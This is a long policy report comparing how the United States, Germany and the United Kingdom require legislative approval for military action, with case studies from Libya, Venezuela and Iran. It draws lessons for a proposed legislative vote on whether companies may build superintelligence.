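# War powers and parliamentary approval of military action as precedents for authorizing superintelligence

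## Approval rules in three countries and the proposal for a vote on superintelligence

Executives and legislatures have long disagreed over who may take a country to war. Presidents and ministers command the armed forces and want freedom to act, while legislatures fund those forces and want a say in their use. The United States, Germany and the United Kingdom have each developed an approval rule, meaning a legal or customary requirement that a legislature agree before, or soon after, the executive takes a given kind of action. Since 2025 a large campaign has demanded public consent for building superintelligence, AI that outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. If the legislature is to give or refuse that consent, the drafters of such a rule may be able to learn from half a century of votes on war.

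### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, launched its one-sentence Statement on Superintelligence on 22 October 2025. The statement, which the forum user plex (2025) reposted the same day in *Statement on Superintelligence*, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project had "strong public buy-in". The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), names among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser, who both advised presidents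 on the use of force. In 2026 the institute's list of open letters showed the figure 134,015 beside the Statement, apparently the number of signatures.

The campaign has not settled exactly what it wants to prohibit. The press release defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. The Statement's introductory paragraph, which thezvi reproduces in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, sets the threshold at "essentially all" such tasks. A system that outperformed everyone at two thirds of them would meet the first definition but not the second. This inconsistency is tolerable in an open letter, but a statute would need a single definition.

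The Statement also does not name anyone to judge whether its conditions hold. In a US poll that the institute published alongside it, 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 64% thought that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, cited the 5% to claim that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence, but people who did not endorse the status quo did not necessarily oppose a race. The 64% figure concerns the safety condition. Even a perfect poll would record opinion on one day, among people who had heard no debate, and its results would not be binding.

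A vote of the legislature is one way to decide whether there is public buy-in. It happens on a known date, after debate, and legislators answer for it at the next election. Germany's highest court has made a similar argument about war, reasoning that the public can form its own view more easily when the opposition can freely debate a deployment in parliament. A referendum might also work, though the United States has no provision for a national one. A legislative vote may not show that buy-in is "strong", however. In all three countries an ordinary majority can approve a war, and a majority of legislators may be a poor guide to what the public will accept, or will keep accepting once it sees the results.

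### Why war is the nearest precedent

The German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008), which concerned a German air mission over Turkey, gives a careful account of why war needs a parliamentary vote. Armed force endangers soldiers' lives, and any deployment can grow from a limited action into a longer conflict, "up to an extensive war". The court accepted that the government knows more than parliament and has more experience of working with allies, which governments usually treat as a reason for parliament to keep out. It concluded instead that parliament's decision on deployments needed protection, because parliament can do little more than monitor the rest of alliance policy.

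The judges also insisted that parliament decide early. Once troops are in place, military needs begin to determine what follows, and the judges refused to accept actions the government had already taken as a substitute for a resolution of parliament. Refusing a deployment in advance also does less harm to a country's alliances than withdrawing soldiers later.

Much of this reasoning fits superintelligence, if the Statement's signatories are right about the danger. The Statement's introduction mentions loss of control, national security and possible human extinction. Prince Harry, one of the signatories, said of the chance to reverse course, "There is no second chance." On that view, a vote held afterward would come too late. But armies belong to the state, whereas the organizations that have declared superintelligence their goal are companies, so an approval rule written to restrain presidents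 and ministers would have to cover companies as well.

Executives most often argue against approval rules by citing the need for speed. When Richard Nixon vetoed the American rule in 1973, he argued that such a law might have made it impossible for the country to respond as it did in the Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 (White House, *Vetoing House Joint Resolution 542*, 1973). According to Strong's *Does Parliament decide on war* (2023), the British prime minister David Cameron cited the need for speed and secrecy as his reason for not asking Parliament before ordering two drone strikes in Syria in 2015.

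The argument that there is no time for a vote is sometimes sound. Nobody would want a public debate the evening before a hostage rescue, and German law makes an exception for such operations. The argument looks weaker as a general objection. By 2013 the German parliament had dealt with more than 70 requests to send troops or extend their missions, and SWP's *When Germany Sends Troops Abroad* (2013), a study from a Berlin foreign-policy institute, found that it decided the urgent ones within a few days. It also approved every request, so the German record shows that a legislature can be quick when it agrees but gives little evidence of how long a real disagreement would take. The same argument is bound to come up over superintelligence, because AI companies are, as Future of Life Institute co-founder Anthony Aguirre describes them, racing toward smarter-than-human systems.

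### Where the three rules come from

The American rule came out of the Vietnam War. Congress had not declared war in Vietnam or Korea, and according to Teaching American History's *Debate to Override President Richard Nixon’s Veto of the War Powers Resolution*, unease over this turned to anger after Nixon bombed Cambodia without congressional approval. Congress responded with the *War Powers Resolution* (1973), a statute on reporting, ending and authorizing the use of American forces in hostilities. Its stated purpose is to ensure that the "collective judgment" of Congress and the president applies whenever American forces enter hostilities, but it does not define "hostilities".

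Nixon called the War Powers Resolution dangerous and unconstitutional, arguing that only a constitutional amendment could alter the president's powers. Congress overrode his veto on 7 November 1973. Voteview's *93rd Congress > House > Vote 412* (1973) records the House vote as 284 to 135, four votes more than the required two thirds. The Senate's margin was wider, at 75 to 18, according to the encyclopedia article *War Powers Resolution (1973)*.

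Senator Thomas Eagleton opposed the resolution from the other side, because he thought the final text gave the president "unbridled, unlimited total authority" to commit the country to war. The dispute is about the 60-day clock, the period after which the president must stop fighting that Congress has not authorized. Some readers take the clock as permission to fight for 60 days for any reason. The Congressional Research Service's *Understanding the War Powers Resolution* (2025) notes that this reading is hard to reconcile with another clause, under which the statute gives the president no authority that he did not already have.

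Congress can authorize military action by declaring war or, short of that, by passing an authorization for use of military force (AUMF), a statute that permits the president to use force. To stop a war, both chambers can pass a concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. The Supreme Court has cast doubt on whether such a resolution can bind him, and Congress now also uses joint resolutions, which he can veto.

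Germany's rule comes from a decision of the Federal Constitutional Court. In 1993 the government approved missions of the Bundeswehr, the German armed forces, in Bosnia-Herzegovina and Somalia, and the Free Democrats and the Social Democrats filed complaints. On 12 July 1994 the court rejected the complaints and held that the constitution allows such missions, but it criticized the government for acting on its own. The headnotes to the court's *Landmark Decision on Foreign Deployments of the Bundeswehr* (1994) require the government to obtain the "(in principle) prior constitutive approval" of the Bundestag, the elected chamber, for any deployment of armed forces. "Constitutive" means that a deployment without this approval is, as a rule, unlawful.

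The judges derived this requirement from the constitution's defense provisions taken together and from German constitutional tradition since 1918, as no article states it explicitly. Lawyers call it the parliamentary reservation (*Parlamentsvorbehalt*), and the Bundestag's *The influence of the Defence Committee on international missions of the Bundeswehr* uses the term "parliamentary army" for the result.

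The court left the details to legislators, who passed the Parliamentary Participation Act (*Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetz*) eleven years later, in 2005. Under the act, the government sends the Bundestag a request that states, among other things, the mission's task, area, maximum number of soldiers, planned duration and likely cost. Members may accept or reject the request but not amend it. Their approval gives the government a mandate for one deployment, within those limits and until its end date. The act requires the kind of yes or no vote that Nixon had wanted from Congress when he complained that the American statute let it end a war by doing nothing.

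The German rule is also the hardest of the three to repeal. *Für eine Stärkung des Parlamentsbeteiligungsgesetzes* (Bald, Barandat, Brzoska and colleagues, 2014), a report by a commission of security researchers and former officers, notes that in 2009 the court placed the requirement for parliamentary approval in the untouchable core of the constitution. The Bundestag Research Services' *Parliamentary authorization of the deployment of armed forces abroad* (2025) confirms that the requirement applies even when Germany defends a NATO ally under attack. It adds that a refusal in such a case would probably clash with Germany's treaty obligations. If Germany itself is attacked, no separate approval is needed, because the Bundestag's declaration of a "state of defense" already authorizes the use of the forces.

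British ministers, by contrast, can legally go to war without a vote of Parliament, because the power to make war belongs to the royal prerogative, the powers of the Crown that ministers now exercise. *'Unconventional Practices'*, an article from the London defense institute RUSI, says the monarch gave up the use of that power to the cabinet over the centuries. The House of Commons normally debated wars after they had begun, but on 18 March 2003 Tony Blair's government asked it to approve the invasion of Iraq beforehand and won by 412 to 149. *Mind the Gap* treats this as the first modern case in which a British government sought and received prior approval.

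That vote gave rise to a convention, which in Britain is an unwritten constitutional rule that is politically binding but not enforced by the courts. The government acknowledged the convention in 2011 and later included it in the Cabinet Manual, its handbook on government. According to the Institute for Government's *Parliamentary approval for military action*, the convention promises the Commons only a debate on military action, not a vote, and it makes an exception for emergencies. In the 2024–26 session, a backbencher introduced the *Military Action (Parliamentary Approval) (No. 2) Bill* to make approval a statutory requirement, but no such statute exists.

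| | Legal source | Act that triggers the rule | Vote before or after | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The Constitution's split of war powers; War Powers Resolution (1973) | Sending forces into hostilities, or where hostilities are clearly imminent | Before, on the statute's own account of presidential power; in practice often after, within the 60-day clock | Congress, by joint resolution (open to veto) or by refusing money; courts have so far declined |
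| Germany | The constitution as the court read it in 1994; Parliamentary Participation Act (2005) | Sending armed forces abroad where they take part, or can expect to take part, in armed operations | Before; after only in imminent danger or for rescues | The Federal Constitutional Court; the Bundestag, by revoking its consent |
| United Kingdom | Royal prerogative, softened by a convention dating from 2003 | "Military action", with no agreed definition | Before, except in emergencies | Members of Parliament, by political pressure alone |

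Sebastian Payne, a witness before a UK parliamentary committee, put Germany, with its parliamentary army, at one extreme. He put the United States and France near the other because the president decides in both countries, regardless of the legal texts.

### Honored, eroded, evaded

Governments have treated these rules in different ways. In this report, an executive honored its rule if it sought a vote and obeyed the result. The clearest British example is from 29 August 2013, when the Commons rejected Cameron's motion on military action in Syria by 285 to 272. Cameron accepted the defeat, as Strong recounts, and no British action followed. A vote that the government wins is weaker evidence that it honors the rule, because it doesn't show whether the government would have obeyed a refusal.

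A rule erodes when governments follow it less often, or in a weaker form, over time. In April 2018 Theresa May ordered strikes in Syria without a prior vote, on the ground that Parliament was in its Easter recess. The strikes looked much like the action the Commons had vetoed. May later suggested that governments need to consult Parliament only about large deployments of ground troops. PoliticsHome reported that during the Iran war of 2026, Keir Starmer ruled out a vote on the action his government had taken so far.

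An executive evades an approval rule when it acts without a vote and argues that the rule does not apply. American presidents of both parties have done this, most recently over Iran. Anderson (2026), in *Law and the Iran War, After the First 60 Days*, describes how Donald Trump wrote to Congress on 1 May, the day the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit expired, that hostilities had "terminated" because the two sides had not exchanged fire since 7 April. American ships were blockading Iranian ports at the time, and on 19 April they had fired on an Iranian-flagged vessel. Anderson thinks the argument is weak. He also thinks that because presidents bother to make such arguments, the statute must still restrain them to some degree, which is a reason to distinguish evasion from open defiance. Evasion is harder to distinguish from erosion, since a rule that governments evade often enough has eroded.

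### The parts of a rule

An approval rule can fail at several points, and the German case that led to the 2008 judgment involves all of them. In February 2003, as an American invasion of Iraq approached, NATO moved AWACS aircraft to Turkey. These unarmed planes carry radar and can direct fighters. German soldiers made up about a third of the crews.

The trigger is the act that requires a vote. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder told the Bundestag that the planes were making routine, strictly defensive flights, and that it therefore had nothing to approve. Timing is when the vote must take place. The FDP, then in opposition, wrote to Schröder on 14 March to demand a vote, more than two weeks after the first planes moved. Information is what the executive must tell legislators before they decide. The judges later held that the government owed the Bundestag an adequate account of the deployment and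 of any allied planning under way.

It also matters who votes, on what question and under what pressure. The strongest pressure is a confidence vote, which a government must win to stay in office. On 20 March, the day the invasion began, the FDP asked the Bundestag to call on the government to seek parliamentary approval. The motion failed by 303 votes to 274, with six abstentions, so a majority voted against claiming the chamber's own right to approve the action.

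The scope of an approval is what it permits, where and for how long. The Bundestag never approved the flights, so no mandate set a troop ceiling or an end date. They continued until 17 April 2003, 105 in all. Enforcement is what happens when the executive acts without approval. The FDP applied to the court on 22 March, and three days later the judges refused to intervene while the mission was under way. On 7 May 2008, five years after the last flight, they ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's rights.

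## Deciding which acts need a vote

An approval rule applies only to the acts its key term covers, and the executive is usually the first to interpret that term. A president or prime minister takes legal advice in private, decides whether the rule covers the planned action, and then asks for a vote or goes ahead. Legislators who interpret the term differently have to argue against an operation that has already begun, usually knowing less about it than the lawyers who cleared it. Anyone drafting such a rule has to decide how broadly to define the term and who may overrule the executive's interpretation.

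### What "hostilities" means

The War Powers Resolution requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities, or into a situation where hostilities are clearly imminent. It also requires a report when troops equipped for combat enter a foreign country, or when a force already there grows substantially, but those reports do not start the 60-day clock. Presidents have used this difference. Anderson explains that a president can describe a report only as "consistent with" the resolution, without naming the provision it falls under, and so leave room to argue later that the clock never started.

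Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* (2026) quotes the House Foreign Affairs Committee's 1973 explanation that it had replaced "armed conflict" with "hostilities" because the new word was somewhat broader. The committee meant it to include a confrontation "in which no shots have been fired" but where there was "a clear and present danger of armed conflict". That definition appeared in the committee's report but not in the statute. The vagueness was partly deliberate. Senator Jacob Javits, one of the main sponsors, admitted at a hearing that people could read the word in different ways and said "that decision would be for the President to make".

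In 1975 Congress asked the executive how it defined "hostilities". The legal adviser of the State Department and the general counsel of the Pentagon answered in a letter that the word meant American units "actively engaged in exchanges of fire" with hostile units. They took imminent hostilities, which also start the clock, to mean a serious risk to American forces from hostile fire, so the clock can start before anyone has fired. But the lawyers considered only fighting by American units and danger to them, whereas the committee had looked for any danger of armed conflict. Later administrations built on the letter. In 1983 the Reagan administration denied that the marines in Lebanon were in hostilities, although repeated attacks on their positions had killed four of them and wounded several dozen. In 1993 the State Department told Congress that "intermittent military engagements" did not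 require withdrawal.

A Just Security article calls it odd to prefer the later opinion of the executive branch, which tried to veto the law, over the understanding of the legislators who passed it. The point is strong, though a committee report is not law and Javits's remark supports the other side. In *Lowry v. Reagan* (1987), a federal judge took the lack of a definition of "hostilities" as a sign that Congress meant the two branches to settle the matter politically, which in practice favors whichever branch acts first.

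Presidents also had a reason to contest the word rather than the time limit. In an opinion for the attorney general, the Justice Department (1980) accepted that Congress could, as a general matter, limit the use of the armed forces to 60 days. A president who accepts the limit but denies that it has been triggered can continue the operation without a constitutional confrontation.

### Libya, 2011

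American forces began attacking Muammar Qaddafi's military on 19 March 2011, under a United Nations Security Council resolution to protect Libyan civilians. Barack Obama reported to Congress by letter within 48 hours. By 4 April the United States had handed leadership of the operation to NATO and moved into a supporting role. It supplied intelligence and refueled allied planes, but it also kept striking Libyan air defenses and firing from Predator drones. The operation continued past 20 May, the 60th day after Obama's letter, without authorization from Congress.

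The administration gave Congress its legal explanation on 15 June, almost four weeks after the deadline. According to Just Security, Obama adopted that explanation against the view of the Office of Legal Counsel, the part of the Justice Department whose advice normally binds the executive. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended it before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 28 June.

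Koh (2011), in *Libya and War Powers*, argued that a combination of four features kept the operation outside the kind of hostilities that the 60-day rule was meant for:

- The mission was limited, because American forces were supporting a NATO operation with a narrow United Nations mandate.
- The exposure of American forces was limited. They had suffered no casualties and were not in active exchanges of fire.
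- The risk of escalation was limited, since there were no American ground troops.
- The military means were limited. Koh contrasted Libya with Kosovo in 1999, where NATO flew more than 14,000 strike sorties and the United States delivered over 23,000 weapons.

He rested the case on the combination of all four. He told the senators that the conclusion might have been different if any of them had been absent or present to a different degree.

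Much of this argument depends on how much danger Americans faced. Koh defended that focus by saying that the Congress of 1973, after Vietnam, worried chiefly about the safety of American troops and about wars the country could not get out of. The text of the War Powers Resolution gives him some support, because its clock starts when American forces are introduced into hostilities. But on this reading, a country able to strike from a safe distance can do a great deal of violence without triggering the rule. *Libya and War Powers* (Fisher, 2011), testimony from the same hearing, treats the "hostilities" claim as one of four that the administration was making. The other three were that the Security Council could authorize the operation, that NATO could add to that authorization, and that the operation was not a "war".

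Senator Richard Lugar asked Koh in writing: if Congress had chosen "hostilities" as a broader term than "armed conflict", was the United States in an armed conflict in Libya? Koh (2011), in *Questions for the Record*, answered that "for purposes of international law" it was. On the House committee's account, an armed conflict should count as hostilities too. Koh had already avoided this conclusion in his testimony by saying that the committee gave "no clear direction" about what either term meant.

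Koh could point out that the leaders of Congress had not objected. John Boehner, the Republican speaker, had said on 1 June that the administration had met the law's requirements, and the Democratic leader in the Senate said the law did not apply to Libya. Their members were less satisfied, and on 3 June the House passed a resolution from Boehner opposing the use of ground troops. It rejected one from Dennis Kucinich that directed Obama to withdraw. The Washington Times (2011) described both as non-binding and estimated that about three quarters of the House had voted for at least one.

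On 24 June, four days before Koh testified, the House defeated two more measures, which it considered under the terms in the Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.J. Res. 68* (2011). One would have authorized a limited operation in Libya, and the other would have limited its funding. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee then approved a text declaring that the operations, including drone strikes, constituted hostilities, although its chairman, John Kerry, had said a week before the hearing that they did not. That text never became law.

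Koh offered his reading "absent a clear Congressional stance", which left Congress room to reject it. The House refused to authorize the operation in Libya or to cut its funding, so Obama's interpretation stood.

### Drug boats and the seizure of Maduro

On 2 September 2025 American forces attacked a boat in the Caribbean and killed 11 people whom the administration accused of smuggling drugs. Donald Trump reported the strike to Congress two days later, according to Just Security's *Expert Backgrounder on War Powers Resolution 60-Day Clock for Boat Strikes*. More strikes followed there and in the eastern Pacific. By 3 November, day 60 of the War Powers Resolution clock, the strikes had killed 64 people, according to Roll Call's *WH Venezuela strikes fall short of triggering legal limits* (2025).

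Elliot Gaiser, the head of the Office of Legal Counsel, told Congress that the strikes were not hostilities and that the administration would not seek an extension or approval, the Daily Herald reported. An unnamed official told the press that the resolution concerns "placing U.S. service-members in harm's way". Drones launched from distant ships carried out most of the strikes, the official said, so the boats' crews could not hurt anyone.

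This reading goes well beyond Koh's, which relied on four features together, including an allied operation and a United Nations mandate. It rests almost entirely on the safety of the attacker, so a president could carry out remote strikes for years without a vote. By September 2026 the House Armed Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Members Meeks, Smith, Himes, and Thompson Introduce War Powers Resolution* put the number of people killed at 227 or more.

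Just Security also finds a contradiction in the administration's reporting. The boats were not in any foreign country's territory, so neither of the other reporting duties applied, and the September report makes sense only if the first strike counted as hostilities. In November, the administration stopped counting strikes of the same kind as hostilities. It could answer that it had reported out of caution, but outsiders cannot examine its full argument because, as Lawfare notes, the Justice Department has resisted publishing the opinion.

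The United States seized the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in Caracas on 3 January 2026. Whether the operation needed a vote in Congress depended first on whether it counted as "war", which the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare. Ruhl (2026) argues in *Reasserting Congressional War Powers* that the Framers left the president only the power to repel sudden attacks, suppress rebellion and command offensive operations that Congress had approved. The Office of Legal Counsel interprets the president's power much more broadly. Under a test that it traces to a 1994 opinion on Haiti, the president may use force without Congress's approval if doing so serves the national interest and if the expected nature, scope and duration of the operation fall short of "war in the constitutional sense".

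The office finished its memorandum on Venezuela on 23 December 2025, eleven days before the raid, and the Justice Department released a redacted version on 13 January. According to Pompilio (2026), in *Trump Administration Releases Legal Opinion on Maduro Capture, Attacks on Venezuela*, the office mainly claimed that the operation was not war in the constitutional sense and that the president has inherent power to order law enforcement, including the arrest of fugitives abroad. Maduro was under indictment in the United States, so the administration could describe the soldiers as helping federal officers carry out a warrant.

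The scale of the plan fit this description poorly. Just Security's *The Trump Administration's Theory of Constitutional War Powers* reports that the memorandum describes more than 150 aircraft, special forces on the ground, a preparatory bombardment, and as many as 75 anti-aircraft sites along the approach. In 1994 the office had cleared the Haiti deployment partly because no bombardment would precede the troops. In 2011 it had cleared the air strikes on Libya partly because no ground invasion would follow them. The Caracas operation combined bombing with ground troops, and the office cleared it too. Its lawyers noted that the United States had suffered 40,934 casualties in Vietnam and thought that even the loss of the whole strike force was unlikely to amount to war.

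Even so, they wrote only that the president "likely could conclude" that the raid fell short of war, not that it was lawful. This left the president, who wanted the operation, to decide whether it needed the consent of Congress.

Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, kept to the same classification afterward. In his prepared *Testimony before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee* (2026), he stated, "There is no war against Venezuela." He had also promised in a letter to seek authorization in advance, circumstances permitting, "should the President determine" that he intended to send forces into hostilities in major operations in Venezuela. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Operation Absolute Resolve* (2026) reproduces the passage. The promise is a real commitment to ask, but the president decides when it applies.

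How Congress can object also depends on the word "hostilities". The resolution gives measures to end hostilities a privileged place on the Senate's agenda, which stops party leaders from keeping them off the floor. In January five Republicans helped Democrats advance a measure against further military action in Venezuela. NOTUS's *Republicans Kill Venezuela War Powers Resolution Before Final Vote* reports that Republican leaders then argued the measure had lost its privilege because no hostilities were under way. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, replied by citing the 16,000 service members deployed at the time, News From The States reported. On 14 January the Senate sided with the Republican leaders by 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie, according to Cyprus Mail's *Senate narrowly blocks effort to rein in Trump's Venezuela war powers* (2026).

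A raid of this kind ends before Congress can vote on it, and under the Senate's January ruling, a vote is no longer guaranteed once the raid is over. The claim four months later that hostilities with Iran had "terminated" also relied on the word "hostilities".

### Germany's trigger: the deployment of armed forces

In Germany the government needs the Bundestag's consent to deploy armed forces. In 1994 the Constitutional Court interpreted deployment to mean involving soldiers in armed operations. The case about the AWACS flights over Turkey in 2003 depended on when that involvement begins. The government said it begins when soldiers use force, and none had. Iraq never violated Turkish airspace, and no AWACS crew directed fighters in combat. The government argued that the flights were otherwise "alliance routine", like the old patrols along the Iron Curtain, and that the Bundestag had covered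 them by approving NATO membership. It also argued that if risk alone were enough to require consent, parliament would have to vote on every routine movement of troops near a crisis.

The Federal Constitutional Court accepted part of this. It required a concrete expectation that German soldiers would be drawn into armed conflict. The mere possibility of fighting does not trigger the rule, because one can hardly ever exclude it where soldiers operate. The expectation had to rest on tangible evidence from the purpose of the deployment, the political and military circumstances, and the powers the soldiers held. The involvement also had to be close at hand, either because fighting was about to break out or because the alliance's procedures had become so automatic that only chance would decide whether Germans took part.

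Soldiers can meet this test without carrying weapons. A crew member who passes on information that directs fire, or who may give orders to shoot, takes part in the operation. It does not matter whether the operation is defensive. Soldiers on a non-military mission who are armed only for self-defense do not meet the test.

The government lost because the evidence had been building for weeks. Turkey had asked NATO for formal consultations about a threat to its security, which no member had done before, and Iraq had threatened every American ally in the region. NATO sent Patriot missiles as well as the planes. On 18 March 2003, two days before the war began, NATO's commander asked for wider rules of engagement. From 20 March, the new rules allowed NATO forces to attack aircraft that entered Turkish airspace with recognizably hostile intent. Surveillance, which had run for eight to ten hours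 a day, became continuous.

Johann-Georg Dora, the general who had commanded the AWACS unit, testified that the crews would have passed targets to the missile batteries and could have directed fighters themselves. The judges found that German involvement in combat at that stage depended only on whether and when Iraq attacked. Dora also testified that Germany could not have withdrawn its soldiers without forcing NATO to end the operation, which weakened the argument that the Bundestag could have waited and decided later.

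The court was equally firm that it reviews the government's assessment in full, leaving the government a provisional judgment only in urgent cases. Doubtful cases go to parliament. The judges held that "alliance routine" has no legal content of its own, and that "deployment" is a constitutional term that an ordinary statute cannot bindingly define. A majority loyal to the government therefore cannot pass a law that narrows which acts need a vote. In the judges' view, the Bundestag had not given up its rights by voting down the FDP's motion in March 2003, and an opposition group may defend parliament's rights in court even when the majority would rather not use them.

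The Parliamentary Participation Act, which came into force while the case was pending, uses a similar test. It exempts planning and preparation. It also exempts humanitarian relief and other assistance in which soldiers carry weapons only for self-defense, as long as there is no reason to expect that they will be drawn into armed operations. A relief mission into a war zone can therefore still need a mandate. Small deployments of lesser importance go through a simplified procedure, but only if they do not involve taking part in a war. The exemption for planning is probably the easiest to abuse, because a government can commit itself to its allies long before any soldier leaves Germany.

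### British pilots in allied units

The British convention applies to "military action", a phrase no statute or court has defined. In September 2014 the House of Commons approved air strikes against the Islamic State group in Iraq, but the motion expressly did not endorse strikes in Syria, which the House approved only in December 2015. In July 2015, in answer to a freedom of information request from the human rights group Reprieve, the Ministry of Defence disclosed that British pilots had already taken part in strikes over Syria. They were embedded personnel, meaning members of the British forces who serve in another country's units and under its command.

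Michael Fallon, the defense secretary, told the Commons that embedded personnel operate as if they belonged to the host country's forces. On that view, the strikes were the host country's military action, not Britain's. In April 2016 Fallon wrote that the convention does not apply to embedded personnel. He declined to define its scope more precisely, because a definition would limit the forces' flexibility.

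A practical argument for the exclusion is that exchange postings would be hard to run if a British pilot had to stand down whenever the unit flew somewhere the Commons had not approved. The German judges considered a comparable arrangement, mixed crews under NATO command, and refused to assess the German crew members separately from the system they served in. An unarmed German at a radar screen therefore needed parliamentary approval, while a British pilot taking part in air strikes did not.

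The War Powers Resolution treats assigning soldiers to accompany foreign forces in hostilities as introducing American forces, but Koh maintained that this creates only a duty to report and does not start the law's 60-day clock. Britain's convention has no comparable provision, and the government's loan of bases to the United States in 2026 exposed a related gap in it.

### Who can overrule the executive

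Germany and the United States came out so differently because of what their courts did, not because one trigger is wider than the other. The House committee's "clear and present danger of armed conflict" is roughly as wide as the German court's concrete expectation, and the strikes in Libya, the attacks on the boats and the raid on Caracas would all have met either standard with little argument. But German judges heard a general testify, examined NATO's rules of engagement and ruled against the government. American judges have dismissed the suits over the 60-day limit without ruling on the merits, so an executive lawyer's opinion becomes the working definition, and the next administration cites it as precedent.

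Koh's defense of the vague word "hostilities" has some merit. Legislators in 1973 could not have foreseen most later operations, and he warned that a mechanical reading could cut off operations Congress had never meant to stop. A tight definition also invites governments to design operations that fall just outside it. The German standard is not tight either, but it works because an outside body applies it and because it depends on what the government can expect before anyone has fired.

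A rule for superintelligence would need a similarly forward-looking test. If the trigger were a system that already outperforms humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, the vote would come only after the system existed, which is the mistake the German judges found in their government's reading. A test modeled on theirs would consider what a developer is trying to build, how close it appears to be, and whether the remaining steps still depend on anyone's decision. But the developer would hold most of the evidence and would be the first to interpret the definition. It could say that its next system was meant only for software and scientific research, well short of "nearly all" tasks, and a legislature without access to its plans and test results would have no way to dispute that.

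## When the vote must come and what happens without one

A rule that requires approval for a military operation must also settle when the vote takes place and what happens without one. Under the War Powers Resolution, as presidents have used it, the executive may start fighting but must stop after a fixed period unless Congress approves. Under the German rule, the government may not start until the Bundestag has approved. Legislative inaction is therefore supposed to end an operation in the United States and prevent one in Germany. But stopping a war is much harder than not starting one, and in the United States the president also judges whether the war has stopped.

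### The 60-day clock

Under section 4(a)(1) of the U.S. War Powers Resolution, the president must report to Congress within 48 hours, explaining why the forces went in, on what legal authority, and how large and long the involvement is likely to be. Section 5(b), codified in Title 50 of the U.S. Code, then allows 60 calendar days. They run from the day the president submitted the report or the day it was due, whichever is earlier, so a president cannot gain time by withholding it. At the end of that period, the president "shall terminate any use" of the forces unless Congress has declared war, passed a specific authorization, extended the period by law, or cannot physically meet because of an armed attack on the United States.

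The statute allows one extension of up to 30 days. To use it, the president must certify in writing that the safety of the troops makes their continued use unavoidable while they withdraw, so claiming the extension also commits the president to withdrawing them.

Congress chose an automatic cutoff because opponents of the Vietnam War had needed a majority to stop it and had struggled to find one. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Authorization for Continuing Hostilities in Kosovo* (2000) quotes federal judge Joyce Hens Green, who explained in 1982 that the cutoff put the burden on the president to seek approval, so that congressional silence could no longer justify a war. The House had first passed a version with a 120-day cutoff.

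The resolution also sets a schedule meant to produce a decision in time. If a member introduces an authorization by day 30, a committee must report one by day 36 and the chamber must vote within three days. The other chamber's committee has until day 46, and both chambers must act on any compromise text by day 60. But either chamber can vote to set these deadlines aside, and no member has to introduce a bill. The schedule can also hinder an authorization proposed late. In the spring of 2026 Senator Lisa Murkowski, a Republican, wanted to propose a limited authorization for the war in Iran. According to Anderson, Senate leaders refused to give it priority because the law does so only for bills introduced at least 30 days before the 60-day period ends.

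Section 2(c) of the resolution recognizes a presidential power to start hostilities only after a declaration of war, under a specific statute, or in an emergency created by an attack on the United States or its forces. The 60 days were never meant as a general license to act without Congress. Brookings' *The Iran War and the War Powers Resolution* (2026) summarizes a seminar for congressional staff at which Tess Bridgeman, who advised the National Security Council on law under Obama, said the date that mattered for Congress was 28 February 2026, when the bombing of Iran began and the president should have sought authorization. In her view, the 60-day clock is a backstop for presidents who have already failed to ask. But public debate has focused on the clock, because section 5(b) sets a definite date while section 2(c) has no deadline and no consequence. CBS News' *Trump tells Congress "hostilities"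 with Iran have "terminated"* (2026), for example, described the law as one under which the president may begin military action without prior authorization.

Presidents have also generally avoided starting the clock. Only one of the 168 reports they submitted between 1975 and March 2017 cited section 4(a)(1). It concerned the recovery of the American ship *Mayaguez* in 1975, which was over by the time the report was made. Congress can set the starting date itself, but it has to pass a law to do so, and the clock was supposed to work without one. Congress did this over Lebanon in 1983, when it also authorized the marines to stay for 18 months.

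### Iran, from the first strikes to the deadline

The attack on Iran was clearly large enough to count, and the dates were equally clear. Just Security calls it the most significant American military action without congressional authorization since the Korean War. By early May, thirteen American service members and thousands of people in Iran had died.

| Date in 2026 | Day of the clock | Event |
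|---|---|---|
| 28 February | before the count | American and Israeli forces attack Iran |
| 2 March | 0 | Trump reports to Congress |
| 7 April | 36 | Trump orders a two-week ceasefire, which he later extends |
| 13 April | 42 | The United States begins to blockade Iranian ports |
| 19 April | 48 | An American destroyer disables an Iranian-flagged ship, and marines seize it |
| 30 April | 59 | Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, tells senators that a ceasefire "pauses or stops" the clock |
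| 1 May | 60 | Trump writes to Congress that the hostilities "have terminated" |

The deadline fell 62 days after the first strikes because Trump took the full 48 hours allowed to report them. Fox News' *Trump sends official notification to Congress on strikes against Iran* (2026) quotes the report's closing phrase, the usual noncommittal "consistent with the War Powers Resolution".

In his letter of 1 May, Trump (2026) gave up that ambiguity by writing that hostilities had begun on 28 February, a concession that presidents of both parties have usually avoided. He then wrote that there had been no exchange of fire since 7 April and that the hostilities were over. He added that the Iranian threat to American forces "remains significant" and that the Pentagon was still adjusting its forces in the region. He did not mention the blockade or claim the 30 extra days, which would have extended his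 deadline to 31 May but required him to promise to withdraw.

On the same day, Trump told an audience in Florida, "We're in a war." He told reporters that every other president had considered the War Powers Resolution unconstitutional. This was wrong, since the Justice Department had accepted the 60-day limit in 1980 and again, for most circumstances, in 1993. But the letter relied only on the claim that the fighting had ended, which allowed the administration to present itself as obeying the law.

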